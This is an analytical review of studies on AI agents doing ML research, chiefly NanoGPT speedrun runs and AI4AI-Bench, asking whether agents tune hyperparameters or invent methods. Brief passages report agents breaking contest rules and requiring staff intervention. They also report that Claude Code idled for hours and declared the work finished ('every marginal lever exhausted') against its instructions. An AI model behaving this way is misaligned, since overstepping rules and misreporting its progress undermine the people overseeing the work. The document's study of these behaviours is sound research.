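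Suppose the standard deviation is 0.0013 between seeds and 0.0003 between repeats of one seed. Comparing two recipes on different seeds would then take about 19 times as many runs as comparing them on the same seed to reach the same precision, since (0.0013/0.0003)² is about 19. Sharing a seed cancels only part of the seed's effect if it suits one recipe better than the other, so an agent still has to confirm the result on several seeds.

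Prime Intellect also gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too high. The agent measured the noise itself in 62 of about 100 runs, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Careful measurement probably helped, but stronger models may be more likely both to measure the noise and to rank high.

#### Lucky agents

Even with a perfect test for recipes, an agent can have a lucky run. Prime Intellect reports that two runs of the same model in the same harness finished about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. That is 8% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro finished 16 steps apart, at 3,042 and 3,058, so their order is very weak evidence of which is better.

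For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued the most promising one after a day. If results follow a bell curve, a typical difference of 54 steps between runs implies a standard deviation of about 48, and the best of three runs is on average about 41 steps better than a typical run. Someone who runs a model once should therefore expect a worse result than the published one. The comparison between models is fair only if each had the same number of runs.

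Chi and colleagues made only one attempt per configuration and task. They report that 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1 and describe these as leaving the repository worse than before. More than half of the 124 scored between 0.09 and 0.1, close enough to the baseline that an unlucky seed could explain many of them. The baseline is also uncertain. On Sokoban, its solve rate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points from the choice of boards, not counting variation between training runs.

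### Tuning and new methods earn the same points

Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the human gap without inventing a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found no such method in any of its 153 runs, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. Some ingredients, such as limits on how far the weights may move in one step, alter the update rule, so they are method changes even if the ideas are old. Others are tuning, such as a schedule that keeps the learning rate high for longer. The figure of 564 steps saved does not distinguish between gains from method changes and gains from tuning.

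The expenditure horizon has the same limitation. Opus 4.8's largest gain in METR's experiment, 0.6 to 0.8%, came from a tuning change: it cut the training schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and gave the last stage a larger share of them. GPT-5.5 gained 0.4% by loading the training data faster, an engineering change that doesn't affect what the model learns. A new loss function that saved 0.4% would have raised the horizon by the same amount.

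A tuning-only control would put an upper limit on how much of an agent's improvement could come from tuning the original recipe. If a thorough search over hyperparameters alone cut the speedrun's baseline from 3,290 steps to 3,200, such tuning could explain at most 90 of the 564 steps Fable 5 saved. But the agent might have saved those 90 steps in some other way, and much of the rest might come from tuning the hyperparameters of a borrowed update rule. To find out, somebody has to read the code and test its parts separately.

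## Classifying what an agent changed

The number of lines an agent edited doesn't reliably distinguish tuning from a method change, because an agent can replace the update rule in one line or rearrange a thousand lines without affecting what the model learns. To tell the two apart, a reader has to check which part of the training procedure each edit affects.

Chi and colleagues did this for the submissions to AI4AI-Bench, using eight families of change:

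| Side | What the agent changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Length of training and how often it saves | Raising the step limit to fill the 12 hours |
| Tuning | Hyperparameters | Halving the learning rate |
| Tuning | Which checkpoint to keep | Keeping the one with the best proxy score, not the last |
| Tuning | Trainable capacity and where it sits | Enlarging the low-rank adapters |
| Method | The loss | Adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model |
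| Method | The source of supervision | Labeling each Sokoban position with a solver's best move |
| Method | The update rule | Replacing AdamW with Muon |
| Method | The training data | Dropping practice problems the model already solves |

A separate language model compared each submission's patch with written definitions and assigned every family that applied. The average submission fell into 3.13 families, since a new loss usually comes with new settings.

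The analysis covers 280 attempts, all except the ten by Kimi K3. Seventeen contained no change that the model could classify. Of the other 263 attempts, 141 (53.6%) made only tuning changes and 122 (46.4%) made at least one method change. The loss changed in 87 of the 263 (33.1%), the source of supervision in 66 (25.1%) and the training data in 21 (8.0%).

Agents changed the length of training or the saving of checkpoints in 253 submissions (96.2%), by far the most common change. Much of that is due to the rules, since an agent told to make good use of a 12-hour run, as in Sokoban, has to train for longer. The number of submissions that made only tuning changes, 141, is therefore more informative.

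### Three submissions that changed the task

Chi and colleagues single out three submissions in which the agent reinterpreted the task. Each agent first built a tool to measure or diagnose something the supplied scripts didn't show.

In the pruning task, one agent added training to a procedure that had none. An early attempt gave a perplexity of 572, far worse than the baseline's 53.4. The agent traced the activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) and found that one step had overwritten the input to layer 0, so the pruning code was reading the activations of layer 31 instead. The final version also used a different rule for choosing and adjusting the surviving weights, before the two rounds of imitation training described earlier.

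For the task of averaging 72 image models, another agent built the fast scoring test described earlier and used it to compare five approaches on the 2,000 proxy images:

| Approach | Proxy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all 72 models (the supplied method) | 68.80% |
| Best single model | 69.35% |
| Average of the most accurate models | 69.45% |
| Averaging weights learned by gradient descent | 70.20% |
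| Adding models one at a time and keeping those that help | 70.25% |

Learning the weights by gradient descent is the most elaborate of the five, but it did no better than the simple selection rule in the last row, and their results differ by one image.

In Sokoban, the tool was the solver whose moves the model later learned to imitate. It also established how high a score was possible.

Training on the solver's labels counts as a method change, but the method isn't new. Imitating an expert is standard practice, and the submission that also labeled positions from the model's own play used a known algorithm, DAgger. The solver could already play the game, so training mainly transferred its skill to the language model. The agent still deserves credit for seeing that imitation would work better here than reinforcement learning.

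### Whether method changes earn higher scores

Submissions with a method change averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for those with tuning changes only. The gap of 0.100 has a standard error of 0.022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Without Sokoban, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so one of the ten tasks accounts for almost half of the gap. Submissions with a method change also scored higher within four of the five models.

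Chi and colleagues warn that this is not a randomized comparison. Stronger systems made more method changes, but they also write better code and choose better settings, so they would probably have scored higher whatever they changed. Comparing submissions from the same model only partly solves this problem, because each model ran at several levels of reasoning effort, and the runs with more effort made more method changes and failed less often.

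The mix of tasks could also create a gap. Averaged over the same 28 configurations, pruning submissions scored 0.32 and submissions to the programming task scored 0.09. Suppose that method changes had no effect at all, but that 80% of the pruning submissions made one and only 20% of the programming submissions did. With equal numbers of each, the averages would be:

with a method change: 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.27

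tuning only: 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.14

That gap of 0.13 would be larger than the real one, even though changing the method had no effect. Excluding Sokoban doesn't rule this out. A fairer test would compare submissions within each task and then average the differences. Anyone can run it, because Chi and colleagues released every scored submission.

Method changes may also be riskier without being better on average. For *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), three models from 2025 proposed hundreds of ideas for improving GRPO and NanoGPT training. A language model then sorted the ideas into hyperparameter changes and algorithmic ones. That gives six comparisons, one for each model on each problem. The algorithmic ideas had the worse average in five of the six, but the better top result in four. GPT-5's ideas for NanoGPT show the pattern (lower loss is better):

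| GPT-5's ideas for NanoGPT | Average loss | Best loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter | 3.254 | 3.195 |
| Algorithmic | 3.894 | 3.170 |

About 85% of these ideas were algorithmic, which gave algorithmic ideas many more chances to produce a top result and may partly explain why their best results were better.

In AI4AI-Bench, the agent could discard its failures before submitting, and a submission that fell below the baseline lost at most 0.1 points. Both rules raise the average score of risky approaches. The scores are therefore evidence for trying method changes when an agent can test them and fall back on something safe, but not evidence that the typical method change improves training.

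### What more reasoning effort changed

The one setting that Chi and colleagues varied deliberately was reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The share of submissions with a method change rose from 8% at the lowest level to 64% at the highest, while the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The full table, with the intermediate means calculated from the published scores, is less tidy:

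| Effort | Submissions with a method change | Mean score, all systems | Mean score, Codex only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Low | 39% | 0.151 | 0.129 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.160 | 0.134 |
| High | 49% | 0.195 | 0.161 |
| Extra high | 65% | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| Maximum | 64% | 0.196 | 0.204 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that higher effort makes agents more willing to change the method, and that this is why their scores rise. The first claim is plausible, but the 8% figure for the lowest effort setting rests on very few submissions. Only Codex offers that setting, three models made 30 attempts at it, and 8.0% must mean two submissions out of 25. From low effort upward, where every model took part, the share of submissions that changed the method rose from 39% to 64%.

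The second half is harder to establish. Between high and extra-high effort, the share with a method change rose by 16 points, but the mean score across all systems fell, largely because of Claude Opus 5's results on Sokoban. Codex's score rose at every step, but about half of the total rise came from Sokoban. On the other nine tasks, its mean rose from 0.097 to 0.153.

Agents also ran more evaluations and edited more code at higher effort. In Codex, the median configuration went from 4 evaluations to 16 and from 18 edited lines to 246, and the median cost per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60. An agent that edits 14 times as many lines is more likely to edit the loss, and a language model reading the longer patch is more likely to label something in it as a method change.

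Some of the improvement came from more attempts producing a usable model. At the lowest effort, six of the 30 attempts failed to produce one and scored zero, compared with one of the 30 Codex attempts at the highest effort. If those six had matched the baseline, the mean at the lowest effort would have been 0.114 instead of 0.094.

### Changes that could go on either side

A change to the learning-rate schedule is hard to classify as tuning or as a change of method. Chi and colleagues list schedules as part of algorithm design, next to losses and update rules, but they also count the learning rate as a hyperparameter. A workable rule is to call the change tuning if someone could write down the whole schedule as a list of numbers before training starts. If the program instead computes each step size from the gradients during the run, the agent has changed the update rule.

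Moving adapters to different layers doesn't change the loss or the update formula, but it determines which parts of the model can adapt, and so may affect what the model can learn. Chi and colleagues treat this as tuning, which seems right because a search program such as TPE could try the same placements from a list.

The weight of a loss term is the hardest change to classify. The definition of a loss change includes adding, removing or reweighting a term, so raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 in L = L₁ + λ·L₂ counts as a method change, even though λ is an ordinary hyperparameter. Some of the 87 loss changes could therefore be pure tuning. It would be more consistent to count a change in λ as a method change only when λ goes from zero to a nonzero value or the reverse. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant, as in the five-number task, should also count as tuning.

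*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* uses a simpler rule, which counts an idea as a hyperparameter change if the existing configuration options can express it. This is easy to apply, but the same idea can then count as tuning in a flexible codebase and as algorithmic in a rigid one. The classification also depends on which version of the code is used for comparison. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that removing the reweighting and clipping from the GRPO loss worked better in that setup. It kept the simpler loss in later rounds and tuned the settings around it until accuracy reached 69.4%. The breakdown lists that result under hyperparameters, although it depended on the earlier change to the loss. Comparing the final code with the original baseline, instead of with the previous round, would avoid this.

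### Depth and novelty

METR's grading of the NanoGPT speedrun, from April 2026, measures something else: how hard the idea behind each record was to see. A METR researcher went through the merged records with the help of Claude Code and gave each one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others widely adopted | The Muon optimizer |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Feeding hashed pairs of tokens into every layer |
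| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | Simple tuning or the use of a library | Lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15 |

Depth and kind of change have to be separate labels, as the moderate example shows. A batch-size schedule is tuning by the rule above, but its contributor told METR that the record took about 40 hours, including reading almost every relevant paper on Muon. The resulting patch was small and made training 2.0% faster. An agent that copies a well-known loss from a paper, on the other hand, makes a shallow method change. The top grade also requires hindsight, because it depends on whether others later adopt the idea.

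METR separately recorded where each idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or libraries produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas a further 3.0-fold and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. One of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Four records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and all four were shallow or moderate and used imported or adapted ideas. METR notes that recent human records look much the same, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

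Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a more systematic way to tell a new method from a merely different one in *When AI Designs AI*. They collected 327 human entries for six tasks, such as image classification and forecasting. For each task, language models and human experts divided the methods into modules and listed the options that people had used for each module. Each method is then described by its option for each module, leaving out hyperparameters, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. If an agent's method matches a human one in every module, the distance between them is zero, however differently the agent tuned it.

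By this measure, 45.3% of the agents' methods exactly matched a human design, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest one in a single module. Only 3.2% didn't fit the modules at all. These figures depend on how finely the experts divided the methods, because broader categories make different methods look alike. Language models also assigned the choices, and people checked only a sample. Still, each claimed difference is tied to a particular module, so a reader can check it in the code.

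### Checking the labels

The finding that most submissions only tune rests on a narrow majority, 141 to 122. If ten of the 141 were really method changes, the majority would go the other way. That would take a net error of under 4%, and Chi and colleagues report no check of the language model's labels against human readers. A benchmark designer could check such a classifier in five steps:

1. Write definitions for every family, with rulings on borderline cases such as schedules and loss weights.
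2. Draw a random sample of submissions and have two people label them independently. The readers should not see the score, the model's name or the agent's own description of its work, which may present a useless mechanism as the main contribution.
3. Calculate how often the two readers agree, corrected for chance. If they agree poorly, the definitions need more work.
4. Settle the disagreements, compare the classifier with the agreed labels and correct the overall counts.
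5. For the submissions that matter most, remove each change in turn and train again.

The usual agreement figure for two readers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the readers agree on 51 of 60 submissions (85%), and each of them calls half of the submissions method changes. They would agree on half by chance, so κ = (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

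*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar check on a related question. Three trained people rated 300 attempts at Kaggle tasks on a five-point scale, according to how far each departed from the agent's earlier attempts. A new learning rate, for example, counted as "Routine". Their agreement was 0.724 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters and for ordered scales. GPT-5's ratings on the same scale had a correlation of 0.732 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.544 for the smaller gpt-oss-120b.

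A correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a judge that rated every attempt one level too high could still have a perfect correlation. A designer needs the judge's actual error rates to correct a count. Bhushan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5's errors depended on the length of the code and found almost no relationship. The same test would be valuable for AI4AI-Bench, where patches grew much longer with effort.

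Once the error rates are known, correcting the share of method changes is simple. Let h be the share of real method changes that the classifier finds, and f the share of tuning-only submissions that it wrongly labels as method changes. Then:

true share = (reported share − f) / (h − f)

AI4AI-Bench reports that 46.4% of submissions changed the method. If the labeling caught 95% of method changes but also counted 20% of other submissions as method changes, the true share would be 35%. If those rates were 80% and 5%, the true share would be 55%, a majority. Random labeling errors would also tend to shrink the measured gap in scores between the two groups, but errors that are more common in long patches or strong submissions could widen it.

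If human labels replace the classifier's labels only in a sample of submissions, the errors in all the others remain. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes this problem. Better methods use the human-labeled sample to correct the estimate for the whole set. One of them works even if the language model is heavily biased, provided that the designer knows how likely each submission was to be sampled.

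Correct labels still don't show which change improved the result. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) tested automated edits to navigation agents by applying each edit separately to the original design. In one system, a single edit raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points, while all the edits from the same search together raised it by 5.6. In another system, one edit lowered the rate by 7.0 points.

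Adding changes one at a time can miss those that work only together. Suppose a submission introduces a new loss and a higher learning rate, with these results:

| | Old learning rate | Higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss | 70% | 68% |
| New loss | 70% | 75% |

The new loss and the new learning rate together gain five points, but neither helps on its own. Removing them one at a time from the finished submission shows that both are necessary, but it overstates the value of the new loss. The score drops seven points to 68% when the old loss runs at a learning rate chosen for the new one. The tester should therefore retune the rest of the procedure after each removal. Here, retuning restores the old learning rate, and the new loss is worth five points.

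Removing changes can also expose code that has no effect. One of the agents credited in the speedrun discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting called `window_size` for months. Someone reading a patch that altered this setting would have recorded a change, even though the patch had no effect on training.

The drawback is the amount of compute required. For an AI4AI-Bench submission with three changes, testing the full version and the three versions with one change removed, on three seeds each, takes 12 training runs. If each run uses its full 12 hours, the total is 144 GPU-hours, not counting any retuning.

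## How often agents tune instead of changing the method

Chi and colleagues found that almost half of the submissions to AI4AI-Bench changed the method. Most other groups that have looked at what agents do describe much more tuning. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups tested different models under different rules and seldom counted the same thing.

### From 50 steps to several days

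*MLGym* (February 2025) reported an early version of this finding. Nathani, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities tested GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B on 13 tasks, from image classification to game theory. The models could improve on the supplied baselines, usually by finding better hyperparameters, but they produced no new algorithms or architectures and no substantial improvements.

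The setup left agents little room to do more than tune hyperparameters. A run ended after 50 steps, and even opening a file or correcting a typo used one. The harness showed the agent only its five most recent actions and their results, so an agent halfway through writing a new loss function could no longer see most of what it had tried.

Some baselines were also weak enough that ordinary improvements could raise the score. The classifier supplied for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 49.7% accurate, while good networks exceed 95%. For a task on whether one sentence follows from another, Nathani and colleagues expected the agent to look for good hyperparameters and a good fine-tuning method. They place the whole benchmark at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, where level 1 means improving a baseline that isn't state of the art and new scientific contributions start at level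 3.

Later studies gave agents days of computing time and a starting point that people had already worked on for months. Several used the NanoGPT speedrun. Intology, an AI company, released *NanoGPT-Bench* in May 2026, and Prime Intellect published one experiment that month and another in August. METR (2026) published the runs behind its expenditure horizon in July.

| Study | Agents | Budget | Best result |
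|---|---|---|---|
| *NanoGPT-Bench*, May 2026 | Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch | About 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs | 9.3% of five months of human progress |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | Two weeks, about 14,000 GPU-hours in all | 2,930 steps (human record: 2,990) |
| METR, July 2026 | Six models | Five days and $10,000 each | Training about 1.5% faster |
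| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | 18 models, 153 runs | Up to 8.7 days on eight H200 GPUs | 2,726 steps (human record: 2,600) |

Intology's agents spent most of their computing time on hyperparameter tuning and rarely attempted algorithmic research. Claude Code and autoresearch considered changes to the algorithm more often than Codex did, but they tended not to implement them, so most of those ideas did not appear in the final code.

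The agents did better than the 9.3% suggests. If people made steady progress over the five months, they took about two weeks to make 9.3% of it, and the agents had less than three days. The agents also had no internet access, while the human contestants could build on each other's entries.

Intology has a commercial interest in general-purpose coding agents doing poorly because it markets its own research agent, Locus. At the launch in November 2025, Intology (2025) called Locus the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI research and development. METR lists one speedrun record credited to Locus and a human partner. The record came from merging several steps of the loss calculation into one faster GPU program, which doesn't change what the model learns.

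### Records built from borrowed parts

In its May experiment, Prime Intellect let the two agents work on the speedrun's optimizer track, with access to the human contestants' entries and pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code). The agents made about 10,000 training runs. Staff stepped in around 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was doing, but sometimes because it had broken a rule or fixated on a single method. The table shows how many training steps each agent's best recipe needed after each phase.

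| Phase | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 3,296 | 3,100 |
| First run, after the agents exchanged notes | 3,205 | |
| Novel ideas only | No improvement | No improvement |
| Second run | 3,037 | 3,040 |
| Third run | 2,950 | 2,930 |

Prime Intellect concludes that the agents are very good at sweeping hyperparameters and stacking known methods, but struggle to come up with new ideas on their own. For example, Claude Code's best recipe counts as a method change because it uses a different update rule from the original Muon, but one of its main parts, a Muon variant called Contra-Muon, came from a human contestant's pull request. Claude Code found that pull request only after the agent had stopped working and Prime Intellect restarted it, which led it to look up the latest pull requests. Neither agent reliably checked for new ones during a run.

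Before the third run, people had overtaken both agents. The agents then built on the human work, and Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990.

The novelty phase tested invention more directly by requiring every idea to pass a check that it was new, not a recombination of ideas from the leaderboard, published papers or the agents' earlier runs. Both agents wrote up plenty of ideas, and Prime Intellect considers the range pretty good, but none of the ideas improved on the baseline.

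Some of those ideas may have deserved a better test. When an agent tried a new optimizer, it didn't always retune the learning rate first, and often went straight to the settings specific to that optimizer. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished decaying, although much of the improvement in loss tends to come at that stage. Prime Intellect names SOAP, a published optimizer, as one the agents may have dropped too early in the first run. In the third run, both agents' best recipes used SOAP for some of the weight matrices, so more tuning in the first run might have shown that it was useful.

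There was also no human control. METR estimates that people spent about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up when they invented a change to the speedrun as when they imported one from elsewhere. So a human contestant who had to avoid every known idea might also have gone two weeks without a record.

#### Grinding and giving up

The two agents got stuck in different ways. Codex never stopped working but could spend hours varying the same few hyperparameters. It used its notes almost as a database, and Prime Intellect thinks this reinforced the local search, since Codex kept documenting and extending whatever it was already doing. Codex took about 74 hours to get from its first test of NorMuon to its first test of MuonEq, even though the two are nearly the same idea. NorMuon evens out the rows of a weight update after Muon's orthogonalization, while MuonEq does so before.

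Claude Code tended to stop. In the first run it sat idle for about 22 hours, although its instructions told it to start a research subagent when it ran out of ideas. After a series of small adjustments failed, it treated the research as finished because it had no settings left to adjust. It wrote "every marginal lever exhausted" and soon afterwards waited two and a half hours for a human to reply.

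Both agents added parts to a recipe much more readily than they removed them. Only about 5% of the runs tested whether the recipe worked as well without a given part. A thorough round of such tests on Claude Code's last recipe, with some settings retuned, saved about 20 steps because several added parts were harmful.

### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that the agents had few ideas of their own because they focused too much on other people's, so it cut off their internet access in the August experiment. It gave each agent the training script with tuned hyperparameters and said that a better method existed.

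The agents did change the method, but only with techniques that resembled published ones. The winning recipes limited the size of updates and changed how the optimizer rescales gradients. Almost every model found the same techniques.

What separated the models was how they ran their experiments. More experiments alone didn't help much, as these figures from Prime Intellect show:

| Model | Experiments in best run | Days | Steps needed |
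|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 2,726 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 2,920 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 3,042 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 3,232 |

The weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after testing them on one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change, row normalization, because of its own scaling bugs. The weaker models also discarded gains that were too small to count as a record on their own.

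The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning β₂, which controls how much weight the optimizer gives to past squared gradients, after other parts of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new normalization had made them useless. When adjusting one setting at a time stopped helping, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that were worse separately but better together. One late retest saved it 31 steps.

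Several of these gains came from tuning by any definition. But the agents had to tune hyperparameters to find out whether a new update rule worked, so tuning doesn't necessarily take time away from changing the method.

Some agents also studied an idea on a small artificial problem before using GPU time on it. Kimi K3's first version of SOAP reached a loss of 4.788, compared with Muon's 3.309. K3 rebuilt the optimizer on a simple test function, found that the updates had become almost unrelated to the gradient, and fixed the fault. The loss fell to 3.571, still higher than Muon's, and K3 rejected SOAP. SOAP was part of the best recipes in the May experiment, so K3's version probably still had a fault or poor settings.

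Prime Intellect was again surprised by the lack of novelty, and says it can't tell whether the speedrun or the models are responsible. The company sells computing power and makes one of the harnesses it tested, so it isn't neutral, but it has published the traces of its runs for others to check.

### People who used agents

In Parameter Golf, OpenAI's eight-week contest, participants could use agents however they liked. They had to train a language model in ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs and reach the lowest possible loss on held-out text. The weights and training code together could take up no more than 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using agents.

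Many submissions made small changes to the leading entries. OpenAI considers this useful on the whole, because good ideas spread quickly and other entrants refined them. But when an entry broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. At the busiest times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, and it built a Codex-based program to flag those that needed human review.

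Some entries went well beyond tuning. OpenAI picked out nine from the main leaderboard and lists four of them as new ideas about the model or its data. One replaced capital letters with special tokens, so the model didn't have to learn "The" and "the" separately. Another was the first accepted entry to make repeated layers work well. OpenAI chose the nine to represent the range of results, so they don't show how common such ideas were.

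They also don't show whether a person or an agent had the idea. At least one idea also seems to closely resemble one from elsewhere. OpenAI credits an entry with adding features from scratch by hashing pairs of neighboring tokens, and METR credits the 62nd record of the NanoGPT speedrun with inventing something very similar.

OpenAI ran a second track for experimental entries, which didn't have to set records. It thinks agents helped most there, because they made it easy to try speculative ideas that a person might not have had time for in a short contest. About half of the entries on that track's leaderboard beat the simple baseline. That result doesn't fit well with the view that agents only tune hyperparameters, but in this contest a person could insist on an unusual idea and leave the programming to the agent.

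### Trying a method change

Agents do try method changes, but the share depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Chi and colleagues counted final submissions. *AutoRSE* (2026), an October benchmark in which agents improve recommender systems, counts experiments, and there only 8.3% were algorithmic:

| Type of experiment | Share |
|---|---|
| Combining several models | 59.0% |
| Tuning parameters | 26.2% |
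| Training strategy | 6.6% |
| Input features | 4.2% |
| Model architecture | 3.1% |
| Objective function (the loss) | 1.0% |

These figures are compatible with the higher share in AI4AI-Bench. An agent could reasonably write a new loss, test it once and then spend 11 experiments tuning it. One of its 12 experiments (8.3%) would be algorithmic, but its submission would still contain a method change.

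Even so, 1.0% is very low. Every combination of model and harness in *AutoRSE* spent more than 80% of its experiments on engineering, so a single agent doesn't account for the average. The most common tactic by far was combining the predictions of several models, which often raises accuracy but doesn't change how each model learns.

METR's July experiment provides a list of the individual changes. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could edit almost any part of the speedrun's training code. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of their main changes the project would accept:

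| Change | Agent | Speed-up | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter schedule with a longer last stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Accept |
| Shorter attention window (how far back the model looks) in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | About 0.6% | Accept, but less general |
| Training past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| Different window in the extension stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | Accept, but less general |
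| Fix for a memory error | Opus 4.8 | About 0% | Reject, no impact |
| Averaging recent output-layer weights for the final check | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Accept |
| Freezing large layers once the loss is near the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| Faster data loading | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Accept |
| Freezing some small parameters for the last 40 steps | GPT-5.5 | 0.1–0.2% | Accept, but less general |
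| More steps at the final learning rate | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | Accept, but less general |

None of the ten alters the loss, the source of supervision or the training data. The two that freeze part of the model come closest to a new update rule, but the freezing is meant to skip calculations near the end of the run.

The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, largely by varying the length of the extension, the averaging of the weights, and how often it checked the validation loss. Opus 4.8 swept dozens more settings after its last successful change. METR adds that big improvements to the speedrun have become harder to find over the past year, so a human starting from the same record would also have had mostly small gains left to find.

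### Whether the changes work

*Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can gain much from changes other than tuning. It describes agents that improve the baselines of 20 scientific benchmarks. In a control experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had the same eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours as in the main experiment but could change only hyperparameters.

On DART-Eval, a benchmark about regulatory DNA, and TIDMAD, one about the search for dark matter, tuning alone recovered roughly half of what the agent gained when it could change anything. On the other benchmarks, tuning recovered only a small fraction. On CheMixHub, for example, which is about chemical mixtures, the agent gained 11.9 when it could change anything and 1.4 when it could only tune, about 12% as much.

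Tuning seems to have helped most where the baselines had not already been tuned, which would explain the difference between the benchmarks. DART-Eval and TIDMAD used fixed hyperparameters for their baselines, whereas CheMixHub ran a proper search. Half of the 20 baselines had already been tuned, which makes this a better test than one that starts from default settings.

The rest of the gain didn't necessarily come from better training methods, because an agent that is allowed to change anything can also enlarge the model, combine several models or build better input features. The control shows that Opus 4.6 made useful changes beyond hyperparameters, but finding out how many of them concerned the loss or the update rule would require classifying them.

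The speedrun's optimizer track, which fixes the architecture and the data, gives more direct evidence of method changes. Changes to the update rule helped most of the August agents beat a baseline that people had already tuned. On the wall-clock track, METR's agents got their gains from schedules, attention windows and faster code. The changes that the maintainer would accept account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer expected those changes to be "less useful for helping out on other models", which is the usual weakness of tuning.

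### Whether they are new

The studies agree much more on novelty. Neither Prime Intellect experiment produced a fundamentally new method, with or without internet access. The four speedrun records that credit an agent also suggest limited novelty. In Yang and colleagues' comparison with human designs, most of the agents' methods stayed close to a human one.

But these results set a high standard. Only a third of the speedrun's later human records rested on an invented idea, and the records leave out the human attempts that failed. Muon, the one early invention among them, is the kind of idea that the whole field produces only occasionally. If one run in 200 led to an idea of that quality, there would still be about a 46% chance of seeing none in 153 runs (0.995¹⁵³ ≈ 0.46). The experiments therefore rule out frequent inventions on this track but not rare ones.

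A smaller kind of novelty, combining known parts in a new way, is more common. Fable 5's pairs of changes and the combinations in Claude Code's best recipe may well be new, even if every part has been published before. Human research also contains a lot of this. None of the studies had reviewers judge human and agent entries without knowing which were which.

### Why the studies disagree

Newer models explain part of the difference. The models that Nathani and colleagues tested in early 2025 found better hyperparameters and little else, while the best models of August 2026 rewrote optimizers and kept careful track of noise. But a stronger model doesn't always turn to the method. Claude Opus 4.8 appears in three of the studies and behaved quite differently in each:

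- On the optimizer track, it got down to 3,018 steps in an experiment where the winning changes were mostly to the optimizer and its schedule.
- On the wall-clock track, it adjusted schedules and attention windows.
- In *AutoRSE*, it spent 83.2% of its experiments on combining models when it ran in Claude Code, and 53.2% in another harness, Terminus-2.

The permitted edits explain much of this. On the optimizer track, an agent that has run out of settings to tune can change little except the update rule. A recommender system can be improved in many other ways, and combining models is an easy one. The same model will change the method more often on a benchmark that rules out the easier improvements.

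Access to human work mainly affects agents' scores. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, GPT-5.5 in Codex got down to 3,296 steps in its first run, when it hardly looked at other people's pull requests, and 2,950 in its third, when it built on the human record. In the August experiment, without the internet, it got down to 3,234. The August run lasted only 1.1 days and started from a better baseline, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that borrowed ideas produced most of the improvement between the two May runs. Prime Intellect reports that cutting off the internet made the August agents slightly more creative. It had also tried a few runs with a tool for searching papers, but the tool didn't lead to a new method, perhaps because the models had already learned the relevant papers in training.

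There is less evidence about models released since August 2026. In Epoch's runs on SDPO, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both replaced the loss they had started with, but they probably already knew the SDPO paper, so the runs are poor evidence of what they would invent themselves.

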